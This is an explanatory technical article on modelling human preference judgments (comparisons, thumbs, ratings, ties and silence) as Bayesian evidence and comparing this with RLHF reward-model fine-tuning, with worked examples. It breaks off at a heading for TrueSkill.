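# Human Preference Judgments as Bayesian Evidence, Compared with Reward-Model Fine-Tuning

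## Judgments, likelihoods and reward models

A preference judgment is one person's verdict on an AI model's output, given as a choice between two outputs, a thumbs up or down, or a score. Raters may be paid annotators or ordinary users. Language model developers collect these judgments in large numbers. Many qualities people want in an answer, such as tone or tact, are hard to specify in advance, and raters find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians.

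There are two main ways to use a judgment. Direct Bayesian updating treats it as evidence about what the rater wants and applies Bayes' rule to get a revised probability distribution. In reward-model fine-tuning, the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers add the judgment to a large dataset and use it to train a second network, the reward model, to score outputs. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score well. This method played a large part in the success of ChatGPT.

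### One choice, several explanations

Suppose a user asks how to reset a router and gets two answers. One is two sentences long, and the other is five paragraphs with headings and a list of precautions. The user picks the shorter one.

A system could draw several conclusions from this choice. The user may prefer short answers in general, or only to practical questions. Length may have been irrelevant, and the user may have rejected the long answer because it described the wrong router. Or the user may have been in a hurry and clicked on whichever answer fitted on the screen. One choice cannot show which explanation is right, but it makes some of them more probable than they were.

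Liu and colleagues use a real comparison as their running example, and it shows how easy it is to confuse the possible explanations for a preference. Two models were asked who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma", and the other replied in two full sentences, naming Cyril Ramaphosa and advising the user to check the latest sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which was both longer and correct, so a system that inferred that the rater likes long answers would probably be wrong.

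Other people's preferences are also relevant. Lambert (2025) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the survey of the same title) that users on average often prefer longer, more complete answers to terse ones. This evidence suggests that the person with the router is somewhat unusual. Whether a system should conclude this or attribute the choice to chance depends on how strong its prior assumptions about users are and how much weight it gives a single click.

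### Bayes' rule, with counts

Bayes' rule makes both of those quantities explicit. Let θ stand for whatever is unknown. The prior, p(θ), is the probability distribution over θ before the judgment. The likelihood term, p(judgment | θ), is the probability of the observed judgment under each candidate value of θ. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior, the distribution after the judgment:

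p(θ | judgment) ∝ p(judgment | θ) × p(θ)

In the simplest case, the only unknown is θ, the chance that a particular user will like an answer in a certain style, such as a terse one. With no information, a system might treat every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. This uniform prior is written Beta(1,1). In general, a Beta(a,b) distribution has density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1) and mean a/(a+b).

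The user now rates four terse answers and gives three thumbs up and one thumbs down. The likelihood of a thumbs up is θ, and the likelihood of a thumbs down is 1−θ. Multiplying the uniform prior by all four likelihoods gives θ³(1−θ), which is the shape of Beta(4,2), with mean 4/6, or 0.67. Adding one to a for each thumbs up and one to b for each thumbs down, in any order, gives the same result without the multiplication.

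The mean is lower than the raw share of thumbs up, 0.75, because the uniform prior acts like two imaginary judgments, one in each direction. The spread matters more. Beta(4,2) has a standard deviation of about 0.18, and there is roughly a one in five probability that the user likes terse answers less than half the time. Thirty thumbs up and ten down would give the same raw share, but the posterior, Beta(31,11), would have a standard deviation of only 0.07. A system that stored only a point estimate, the single best-fitting value with no measure of its uncertainty, could store 0.75 in both cases and lose this difference in uncertainty.

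The calculation assumes that θ does not change between judgments and that the judgments are independent given θ. The independence assumption fails when a user who is annoyed by the first answer marks down the next three as a result.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A thumbs up concerns one output. The choice between the two router answers concerns a pair, so the likelihood term needs a rule that connects the quality of both answers to the probability of choosing either. Nearly all work on preference judgments starts from the same rule, the Bradley–Terry model:

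P(A preferred to B) = σ(β[r(A) − r(B)])

A and B are two answers to the same prompt. The scores r(A) and r(B) represent how good each answer is by the rater's own standards, and nobody observes them directly. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number into a probability. The parameter β measures how consistently the rater picks the higher-scoring answer, from picking at random when β = 0 to nearly always picking the higher-scoring answer, however small its lead, when β is very high. With β = 1, the probability that the rater picks A is 0.5 if the scores are equal, 0.73 if A leads by one point, and 0.95 if A leads by three points.

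The formula is much older than language models. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) trace its history in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone modelled comparisons as contests between two noisy sensations. This leads to a similar formula with a normal curve instead of a logistic one, and the two usually give very similar results when fitted to data. Ernst Zermelo arrived at the logistic version in 1928 while working on chess tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and in 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice, roughly that the odds between two options should not depend on which other options are available.

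Another derivation that Hamilton and colleagues describe, from I. J. Good in 1955, is perhaps the easiest to grasp. It assumes that odds multiply along a chain. For example, if a rater favours A over B at two to one, and B over C at three to one, then the rater favours A over C at six to one. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the log-odds add correctly along every chain only if each item has a score and the log-odds between two items equal the difference between their scores. The formula does not prove that people's judgments follow this rule, and they may not.

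### What comparisons cannot reveal

The scores enter the formula only through their difference. Add any constant c to both and it cancels:

[r(A) + c] − [r(B) + c] = r(A) − r(B)

Scores of 2 and 1 for the two router answers therefore predict the same choices as scores of 102 and 101, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the two pairs. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual remedies: make all the scores sum to zero, or fix one item's score at zero. Either works, since the choice between them is a convention.

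For language models, the gap is slightly wider than this suggests. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so the constant can be different for every prompt. If an answer about routers scores 5 and a poem scores 3, we cannot conclude that the router answer is better, or even that raters would like it more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons and warns against treating it as an absolute measuring device.

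Preference judgments also can't determine the size of the score differences. Multiplying β by any positive number k and dividing every score by k leaves the product inside σ unchanged. A rater with β = 1 who sees a two-point gap picks the better answer with probability 0.88, and so does a rater with β = 2 who sees a one-point gap. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, meet the same problem when they infer players' payoffs from their moves in competitive games, because a highly consistent player with little at stake looks just like an erratic player with a lot at stake.

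The comparisons alone cannot fix the scale. Virk and colleagues assume a known overall size for the payoff parameters. If that size is wrong, their estimate of the players' consistency is off by the same factor, but the error does not affect the estimated relative importance of the game's features. Work on RLHF mostly sets β to 1, often without comment, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes this step explicit by deriving the Bradley–Terry formula from a more general model of noisy scores, which requires fixing the scale of the noise at 1. When the scale is fixed this way, large score gaps may mean that the answers differ greatly in quality, or merely that the raters were consistent. Estimating β separately requires extra information, such as judgments on items whose true scores the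 researchers already know.

Money can supply the missing unit. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) used a language model to guess a traveller's tastes before the traveller had made any choices. The coefficients of a choice model have no natural units, so asking the language model for them directly would not have worked. Arcanjo, Li and Stein instead asked it how many Swiss francs the traveller would pay to save an hour, and converted the answer. They still needed a separate constant to set how much one step in price counts in the choice formula.

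### Policies, reward models and distance between them

A language model produces text one piece at a time, drawing each piece at random with probabilities that depend on all the text before it. Together, these probabilities determine how likely the model is to give each possible answer to a prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution over answers a policy. Training a policy means shifting probability from some answers to others. For example, a model might give the short router answer one time in ten before training and one time in two afterwards.

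A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, its estimate of r. Developers usually build one from an existing language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with a small layer that outputs a score. They then train the network so that its scores, fed into the Bradley–Terry formula, make the judgments in the dataset as probable as possible. The trained model, unlike a table of scores for known items, can score answers that no rater has seen, though those scores may be wrong.

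Since they may be wrong, developers do not let the policy chase them freely. They keep a copy of the model from before preference training, the reference model, and penalise the policy for moving away from it. The usual measure of how far it has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log[P(y)/Q(y)]

Here P is the trained policy, Q is the reference model, and the sum runs over all possible answers y. For each answer, the ratio P(y)/Q(y) is how many times more probable the answer is under the trained policy than under the reference model. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over answers drawn from the trained policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the reference model gives the short and the long router answer equal probability and the trained policy gives the short one 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37, using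 natural logarithms. The divergence grows without limit as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model would almost never give. A weight, τ, sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

### The two approaches side by side

Direct Bayesian updating treats parameters that describe the rater as unknown and revises the distribution over them after each judgment. In the method of Arcanjo and colleagues, for example, each traveller has a list of coefficients for factors such as price and travel time. The system begins with a prior over those coefficients and, after every observed choice, multiplies in a likelihood term from the version of the Bradley–Terry formula that covers more than two options. It then uses the resulting posterior to predict the next choice. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studies a similar task,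 in which an assistant recommends flights over several rounds and is told after each one which flight the user liked best. The paper distinguishes the assistant's beliefs about the user, the probabilities the assistant assigns to the options, and the flight it finally recommends. The distinction matters because a further rule is needed to turn a posterior into an answer.

In Lambert's basic recipe for reward-model fine-tuning, developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, collect judgments on its outputs, and train a reward model on those judgments. They then have the language model (the policy) generate new answers, score these with the reward model, and use an algorithm, typically a policy gradient method, to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, subject to the KL penalty. The raters' judgments reach the policy only through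 the reward model's scores, so the raters can finish their work before the policy changes.

Three questions separate the two: what gets updated, how much uncertainty the system keeps, and what it assumes about the rater.

In the router case, direct updating can change the estimate for this one user and leave the language model's weights alone. Fine-tuning changes weights that serve every user and every prompt, and the user's click is only one of thousands of entries in the training data. Lambert notes that this training tends to make models more verbose because it fits the average preferences of many raters, so a person who picked the short answer may well get longer ones.

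The width of a posterior expresses its uncertainty and determines how far the next judgment moves it. This helps only if the width is sensible. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked their language model for plausible ranges as well as best guesses, the ranges were so narrow that they had to be widened about 16-fold before the system could learn from real choices. A standard reward model returns a single number with no measure of uncertainty, whether its dataset held a thousand similar comparisons or none. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) presents reward-model training as an application of Bayes' rule, with a prior over the network's parameters, but the procedure keeps only the most probable values.

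Both approaches need an assumption about the rater, a rule that links what people want to what they choose, and either can adopt a bad one. The simulated user in the flight task always picks the best option, while the travellers in *Agentic-Priors* choose with random error. Standard RLHF also allows for error, but it uses one β for all raters. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object that this treats every lapse as the same kind of random noise, when cognitive biases can push many raters in the same wrong direction.

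## Writing a single judgment as a likelihood term

Bayes' rule requires a likelihood term for every judgment. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, the two decisions that define an RLHF method are the formula for this term and the algorithm that trains the policy. The Bradley–Terry model covers choices between two outputs. But people also click thumbs up or down, give marks out of five, decline to choose or do nothing, and each of these needs its own formula and assumptions.

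### A taste for brevity

Suppose a system is estimating a user's taste for brevity, w, which is +1 if the user likes short answers, 0 if length makes no difference, and −1 if the user likes long ones. The system starts with equal probability on all three values. An answer's score r is w times its brevity, so if answer A is one unit shorter than answer B, then r(A) − r(B) = w. With β = 1, the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing A is σ(w). The user chooses A, and later chooses the shorter answer again from a similar pair.

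| | w = +1 | w = 0 | w = −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Likelihood of choosing A | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.269 | |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.244 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.500 |
| Posterior after one choice | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 1 |
| That posterior × likelihood | 0.356 | 0.167 | 0.048 | 0.571 |
| Posterior after two choices | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 1 |

Each posterior is the line above it divided by that line's total. Each total is the probability the system would have given the user's choice just before receiving it. The system would have given the two answers equal probability the first time (0.50) and the shorter answer a slightly higher probability the second time (0.57).

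Two choices in the same direction still leave considerable doubt, because with β = 1 even a user who likes short answers picks the longer one more than a quarter of the time. Had the user chosen the longer answer the second time, the posterior would have been 0.31, 0.39 and 0.31, which slightly favours indifference. A larger difference in length makes a choice stronger evidence. If A had been three units shorter instead of one, a single choice would have left only 0.03 on w = −1.

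If Thurstone's normal curve (the probit model) replaces the logistic function and the two scales are matched, a user with w = +1 chooses A with probability 0.72 instead of 0.73. The curves differ more when one answer is far ahead. If A leads by six points, the rater picks B about once in 400 tries under the logistic model and less than once in 4,000 under the probit. A single accidental choice of B would therefore move the posterior much further under the probit model.

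### Thumbs and marks

The previous section gave a thumbs up an unknown probability θ and counted. That is enough to predict more thumbs, but it does not connect them to scores or to w. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, supply the connection with a general scheme, which they developed for robots. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has shown the person a list. The system designer has to write down the options and decide which output each option stands for. The probability of choosing option c is then

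P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where ψ(c) is the output that option c stands for and the sum runs over all the options. This is the likelihood term, and Bayes' rule does the rest. When the options are two outputs on a screen, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

For thumbs, Jeon and colleagues let "up" stand for the output that the person got and "down" for the output that the person expected. A thumbs up is then a comparison with an answer that nobody wrote:

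P(thumbs up for A) = σ(β[r(A) − r(expected answer)])

In the brevity example, a thumbs up for a short answer gives the same update as a choice of A, provided the user expected an answer one unit longer. If the user expected an equally short answer, the likelihood is 0.5 for every value of w, so the thumbs up gives no evidence about brevity.

Some evidence suggests that people judge behavior against their expectations. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to teach a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without stepping on green squares. The researchers scripted the dog to behave badly, passably or well in the first two rounds, depending on the participant's group, and passably for everyone in the third. Participants gave feedback on a scale from −50 to 50. For the first step of the third round, the average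 was +9.8 among those who had watched a bad dog, −18.3 among those who had watched a passable one and −10.8 among those who had watched a good one. The researchers had also told participants in advance whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", so part of the effect may come from the description.

A chatbot user could easily behave the same way. After a morning of five-paragraph answers, the user might give a three-paragraph answer a thumbs up. A month later, when short answers have become normal, the user might give the same text a thumbs down. A system with a fixed threshold would wrongly treat the two ratings as contradictory.

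Marks out of five allow two treatments. The simpler one assumes that the mark equals the score plus normally distributed noise, so the likelihood is a bell curve around r(A). This makes the arithmetic easy, but it assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5, and it ignores the fact that nobody can give a 6. An ordinal model assumes only that the marks are in order. It adds noise to the score and places cut-points along the scale, and the mark depends on which two cut-points the noisy score falls between. With logistic noise, cut-points at −3, −1, 1 and 3, and β = 1, the probability of a 4 is

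σ(3 − r) − σ(1 − r)

This probability is 0.46 for an answer with a score of 2 and 0.22 for one with a score of 0 or 4. A rating of 4 is therefore evidence against a very high score as well as a mediocre one, whereas a thumbs up is never evidence against a very high score. However, the cut-points are also unknown. A strict rater's 3 may mean the same as a generous rater's 5, so a system that gives everyone the same cut-points will treat a strict rater's low ratings as signs of disappointment.

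The strength of a reaction may also have little to do with quality. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, point out that a person who gives repeated or emphatic feedback may be frustrated or reacting to how the whole session is going. They suggest that intensity, if it means anything, may reflect how certain the person is that the action was right. Their experiments allowed only one strength of praise and one of punishment.

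### No preference

Many rating forms include a "no preference" button, but developers often discard those judgments. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, whose developers discarded pairs of similar responses. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow ties, but statisticians extended it to include them more than fifty years ago. Below, d stands for β[r(A) − r(B)].

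Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that people cannot perceive differences below some threshold α. The rater chooses A with probability σ(d − α), chooses B with probability σ(−d − α), and otherwise declares a tie. Davidson (1970) wanted the odds between A and B to stay exactly as they are in the Bradley–Terry model, and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. This gives

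P(tie) = 2ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)

where ν sets how common ties are. Chen and colleagues chose α = log 3 and ν = 1, so that two equally good answers tie half the time.

With these values, the brevity example gives the following posteriors after one judgment.

| Judgment | Model | w = +1 | w = 0 | w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | Rao–Kupper | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| No preference | Davidson | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
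| Chooses A | Rao–Kupper | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Chooses A | Davidson | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

A tie is weak evidence that the user does not care about length. Offering a "no preference" button also changes how much evidence an ordinary choice provides. Under the Rao–Kupper model, a user who chose A when they could have said "no preference" must have noticed a difference, so the choice is stronger evidence than the same choice without the button (0.57 versus 0.49). Under Davidson's model, the button makes hardly any difference.

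Dropping ties is reasonable when estimating which option people prefer, but not when estimating how strongly they prefer it. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) drops them when calculating how many judgments it takes to find out which of two models people prefer, on the ground that decisive choices carry the most information about the direction of preference. If ten raters choose A, five choose B and 85 see no difference, dropping the ties leaves what looks like a two-to-one preference for A. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses this kind of bias in measured preference strength and proposes a correction.

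Chen and colleagues tested the tie formulas on translation and summarization, using direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Performance fell when they entered near-equal pairs as ordinary wins. With either tie formula, they could include the same pairs without that loss, and the policy stayed closer to the reference model. A policy trained only on clear wins was also overconfident about near-equal pairs, nearly always implying a probability close to 0 or 1 that a particular answer would win. However, people did not label any of these pairs as ties. For translation, the researchers took the two outputs with the closest automatic quality scores.

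Real ties have causes that neither formula includes. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) looked at 3,000 votes from LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the questions GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 1.35 times as likely on those it rated most objective. If both models correctly name the capital of France, their answers are about equally good, but that is no reason to think the models themselves are equally good.

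### Three things a click may be evidence about

The same problem comes up with any judgment. The user's click on the short router answer may be evidence about the quality of that answer, the user's general tastes, or the settings of the system that wrote it. The designer has to choose which of these to treat as the unknown, and that choice determines what the system learns.

Suppose the only unknown is how much better this answer is than its rival, with +1, 0 and −1 equally probable. The arithmetic is the same, so the posterior is again 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. But the system has learned nothing about other questions, so if the user next asks about a printer, the probability of choosing the shorter answer is still 0.50.

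If the unknown is the user's taste for brevity, the update also applies to the printer answers. The probability that the user chooses the shorter one rises to 0.57, as long as the gap in length is the same.

Or suppose the system has a "terse" setting and a "full" setting, and each produced one of the two answers. The unknown could then be the share of comparisons that the terse setting would win. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* defines its unknown this way, but with two models instead of two settings. With a uniform prior, one win for the terse setting gives a Beta(2,1) posterior, which raises its expected share from 0.50 to 0.67. That share reflects everything the setting affects, including headings, tone and mistakes, and it applies only to the mix of questions and raters in the comparisons.

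The jump to 0.67 is larger than the jump to 0.57 only because the priors differ. The uniform prior allows a setting that wins almost every time, while in the brevity model even a user who strongly prefers short answers chooses them only 73% of the time.

A system can also infer several unknowns at once, using the likelihood to work out how much a choice changes the probability of each. Suppose that, apart from length, answer A may be three points better than B, three points worse or equal, each with probability one third, perhaps because one of them describes the wrong router. A single choice of A then raises the probability of w = +1 only to 0.41, not 0.49, because a difference in quality could also explain the choice. Later choices on other topics would distinguish the two explanations, since a taste for brevity would affect those choices too and the router mistake would not.

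### Right and wrong labels

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) treats the agent's behaviour itself as the unknown. The agent learns to play a game while a rater labels some of its moves "right" or "wrong". The aim is to estimate the probability that a given action is good in a given situation.

They assumed that each label is correct with probability C, independently of the others, and that before any labels an action is as likely to be good as bad. Suppose the rater has labelled the action "right" R times and "wrong" W times. Then

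P(labels | good) = C^R × (1−C)^W

P(labels | bad) = (1−C)^R × C^W

Dividing both by C^W × (1−C)^W changes nothing in the comparison and leaves C^Δ and (1−C)^Δ, where Δ = R − W is the lead of "right" over "wrong". Since the priors are equal, Bayes' rule gives

P(good | labels) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, this is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. Each "right" from this rater multiplies the odds that the action is good by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "wrong" divides them by 4. Two "right" labels therefore take even odds to 16 to 1. If C = 0.5, the labels have no effect.

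The result depends only on how many more "right" labels there are than "wrong" ones. Two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones give 0.94, and so do twelve "right" and ten "wrong". The Beta calculation in the previous section would treat these cases very differently because it allows any value of θ, while here the chance of a "right" label can only be 0.8 or 0.2. A 12–10 split gives reason to doubt that the rater is 80% accurate, but the formula treats C as known.

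Griffith and colleagues then assumed that the rater has just one best action in mind, so praise for one action counts against the others. They multiplied the resulting probabilities by those the agent had estimated from its own experience of the game, and used the product to choose the next move.

The usual alternative was to turn labels into numerical rewards, for example +100 for "right" and −100 for "wrong". The number could be added to the game's own reward (reward shaping) or only influence the choice of move (action biasing). Either way, somebody has to choose its size and how quickly its influence builds up and fades. Griffith and colleagues compared their method with reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated rater. With perfect labels after every move, their method gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger over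 an agent without labels, as a fraction of the maximum possible reward. Action biasing came second, with gains of 0.58 and 0.16. Across eight combinations of game and label quality, their method did best in six and action biasing in two.

The more informative experiment varied the size of the reward. In Pac-Man, action biasing with a reward of 1,000 did better than the agent without labels when the labels were 80% accurate, but far worse when they were 55% accurate. So the right reward size depends on the rater's reliability, which C represents. It also depends on the game. On a larger Frogger board, all three reward-based methods made almost no difference at their old settings, while the Bayesian method still helped without adjustment.

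These comparisons somewhat favour the Bayesian method, because the simulated rater made mistakes in just the way the formula assumes. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) set C to 0.7 and repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 volunteers, who labelled moves in recorded games. On one board the agent averaged 426 points without labels, 444 with labels from a simulated rater and 462 with labels from people. On the other, the averages were 354, 372 and 413. The volunteers' labels helped more because the volunteers could recognize several winning strategies, while the simulated rater knew only one and marked down every other.

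### What silence means

Those volunteers gave no label 30% of the time. Griffith's rule skips these cases, which is correct only if people are as likely to stay silent after a good action as after a bad one.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, replaced this assumption with a model of when people speak. The rater first decides whether the action was right, and is mistaken with probability ε. A rater who thinks it was right stays silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise praises it. A rater who thinks it was wrong stays silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise punishes it. Silence can therefore arise in two ways in each case:

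P(silence | right action) = (1−ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1−ε)μ₋

The table below uses ε = 0.1 and gives the action an even chance of being right beforehand.

| Rater's habit | μ₊ | μ₋ | P(silence), right action | P(silence), wrong action | P(right) after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises, seldom punishes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Responds to nearly everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
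| Punishes, seldom praises | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Seldom praises, never punishes | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.48 |

Silence can be strong evidence for or against an action, depending on the rater, but it is almost no evidence if the rater hardly ever gives feedback. Explicit praise is (1−ε)/ε times as probable after a right action as after a wrong one, whatever the values of μ₊ and μ₋, so each instance of praise is equally strong evidence whether the rater praises rarely or often. For explicit labels, the model is the same as Griffith's rule with C = 1 − ε.

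To test the model, the researchers had volunteers train a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A rat appeared at one of twelve points, the dog ran in one of four directions, and the volunteer could reward it, punish it or do nothing. Their strategy-aware Bayesian learner (SABL) began with the four directions equally probable for each starting point, updated them by Bayes' rule after every run and chose the most probable. Two other learners counted each reward as +1 and each punishment as −1, and chose the direction with the highest average. SABL learned all twelve correct responses in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the other two.

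In this study SABL assumed equal values of μ₊ and μ₋, so it ignored silence, and silence could not have contributed to that result. Its advantage came from treating clicks as fallible evidence instead of as amounts, and perhaps partly from keeping only the last click after each run, which let people correct a slip. The other algorithms added all the clicks together.

A second study did test the use of silence. I-SABL, an extended version of SABL, started without knowing the rater's habits. Once explicit clicks had made the right response to some rats fairly clear, it could estimate whether the rater tended to stay silent after right moves or wrong ones, and use that to interpret silence elsewhere. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. The gap appeared only late in training, as expected, since the learner needs some explicit clicks before it can interpret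 silence. However, only 26 people finished training at least one dog, and most participants had experience training real dogs.

That experience matters because many dog trainers deliberately reward good behaviour and ignore bad. Across the two volunteer studies, people mostly praised right moves and stayed silent after wrong ones in 125 of 227 sessions. The pattern almost disappeared when Loftin and colleagues later ran the task with paid online workers. With the same cartoon dog, these workers responded to both right and wrong moves in 151 of 178 sessions, so their silence would have been much less informative. Simulations in the 2014 paper suggest that I-SABL loses little in such cases, so the main drawback of modelling silence is the extra computation.

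Cederborg and colleagues also tried treating silence as a label. Counting it as "right" improved the Pac-Man agent's scores, even when the researchers had told volunteers that the agent would take silence as criticism. This improvement may be due more to the quality of the recorded games than to people staying silent when they approve. The researchers found that labelling every recorded move "right" also worked better than labelling every move "wrong", because the recorded games were better than random play.

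Jeon and colleagues treat the type of feedback as a choice, with silence as one of the options. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it or explain what was wrong, which suggests that stopping it was the more fitting response. Likewise, a user who stops a long answer halfway could have clicked thumbs down, typed "shorter, please" or read on. If the judgments are independent given the scores, a system can multiply the likelihood terms for clicks, corrections and interruptions, with a separate β for each type. The main weakness, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody observes the list of options, and assuming the wrong list can lead to a wrong conclusion. If a user says nothing because the doorbell rang, for example, the silence is not a choice about the answer.

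## Updating locally, one judgment at a time

The brevity example could list every candidate value because there were only three. Ten tastes with three values each would give 59,049 combinations, and even a small neural reward model has thousands of weights. To update after every click, a system needs a compact description of its posterior and a way to revise it with little computation. Such an update is usually called "local", a term that can mean three different things.

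### Three senses of "local"

An update is local in time if it uses only the newest judgment. Bayes' rule allows this because the old posterior can serve as the new prior:

p(θ | first n judgments) ∝ p(judgment n | θ) × p(θ | first n−1 judgments)

This is exact if the judgments are independent given θ and the system keeps the whole posterior. The Beta calculation meets the second condition because its two counts fully specify the posterior, so the system can discard the individual judgments. If tastes change over time, the system can widen the posterior a little before each update, which is also exact if tastes drift in the way the system assumes.

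An update is local in parameters if it changes only the parameters that the judgment concerns. Suppose the likelihood term depends on a user's taste for brevity but not on their taste for humour. The judgment then leaves the estimate for humour unchanged if the prior treats the two tastes as independent, but can change it if the prior links them.

An update is local in outputs if it changes the scores of only those answers that resemble the judged answers, A and B. This holds exactly only if, before the judgment, the scores of all other answers are independent of the score difference between A and B.

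A method can be local in one sense and not in the others. For example, a system might use only the newest judgment and still change the score of every answer it could give.

### One step with two weights

Suppose a system describes a user with two weights, w₁ for brevity and w₂ for informality, and scores an answer as w₁ × brevity + w₂ × informality. The weights have independent normal priors, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Answer A is one unit shorter than B and equally informal, so the feature difference is (1, 0). The user chooses A, and β = 1.

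The posterior for w₁ is proportional to σ(w₁) × exp(−w₁²/2). This isn't a Gaussian or any other standard distribution, and every further choice multiplies in another logistic factor, so no short list of numbers can summarize all the past choices the way the two Beta counts did. The usual solution is to approximate the posterior with a Gaussian, and there are three common ways to choose one.

The Laplace approximation finds the most probable parameter values and centres a Gaussian there, with a width that matches the curvature of the log posterior at that point. After each judgment, assumed-density filtering replaces the posterior with the Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, then uses that Gaussian as the next prior.

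The extended Kalman filter, which engineers developed for tracking moving objects, replaces the logistic curve with a straight line that touches it at the current estimate. It then treats the choice, coded as 1 for A and 0 for B, as a noisy measurement of the height of that line. In this example the steps are:

1. Predict the choice. With both means at 0, the probability of A is σ(0) = 0.5, so the prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
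2. Find the slope of the line. The logistic curve has slope p(1−p) = 0.25 here, and multiplying by the feature difference gives 0.25 for w₁ and 0 for w₂.
3. Add up the variance of the prediction. Uncertainty about w₁ contributes 0.25² × 1 = 0.0625 and the randomness of the choice contributes p(1−p) = 0.25, for a total of 0.3125.
4. Calculate the gain, which is the prior variance times the slope, divided by that total: 1 × 0.25/0.3125 = 0.8.
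5. Move the mean by the gain times the prediction error: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.
6. Reduce the variance by the gain times the slope times the prior variance: 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.8.

The second weight has a gain of zero, so it keeps its mean of 0 and its variance of 1.

All three methods give similar results after one choice:

| Method | Mean of w₁ | Variance of w₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Kalman filter | 0.400 | 0.800 |
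| Laplace approximation | 0.401 | 0.806 |
| Assumed-density filtering (the exact mean and variance) | 0.413 | 0.829 |

Suppose that earlier users who liked short answers also tended to like informal ones, so the prior gives the two weights a correlation of 0.5. The calculation for w₁ is the same as before. For w₂, step 4 uses the covariance with w₁ instead of the variance, so the gain is 0.5 × 0.25/0.3125 = 0.4. The mean of w₂ rises to 0.2 and its variance falls to 0.95, even though the two answers were equally informal. The judgment and the likelihood term are the same in both cases, so whether the update is local in parameters depends on the prior.

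### When order starts to matter

Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whatever order the judgments arrive in, because it multiplies their likelihoods and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. If a system replaces the posterior with an approximation after each judgment, the result may depend on the order.

This example uses only the brevity weight, the same prior, and two judgments that point in opposite directions. In one, the user picks the shorter of two answers that differ in length by one unit. In the other, the user picks the longer of two answers that differ by three.

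| | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, either order | −0.39 | 0.41 |
| Extended Kalman filter, small difference first | −0.41 | 0.35 |
| Extended Kalman filter, large difference first | −0.29 | 0.29 |

The filter makes its straight-line approximation at the current estimate, which depends on the order of the judgments. Both of its variances are also too small, so the next judgment will move the mean less than it should. Since each approximate posterior becomes the next prior, such errors can build up. A system that had kept both judgments could go back and correct the errors, but a system that is strictly local in time can't, because it doesn't keep past judgments.

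### TrueSkill

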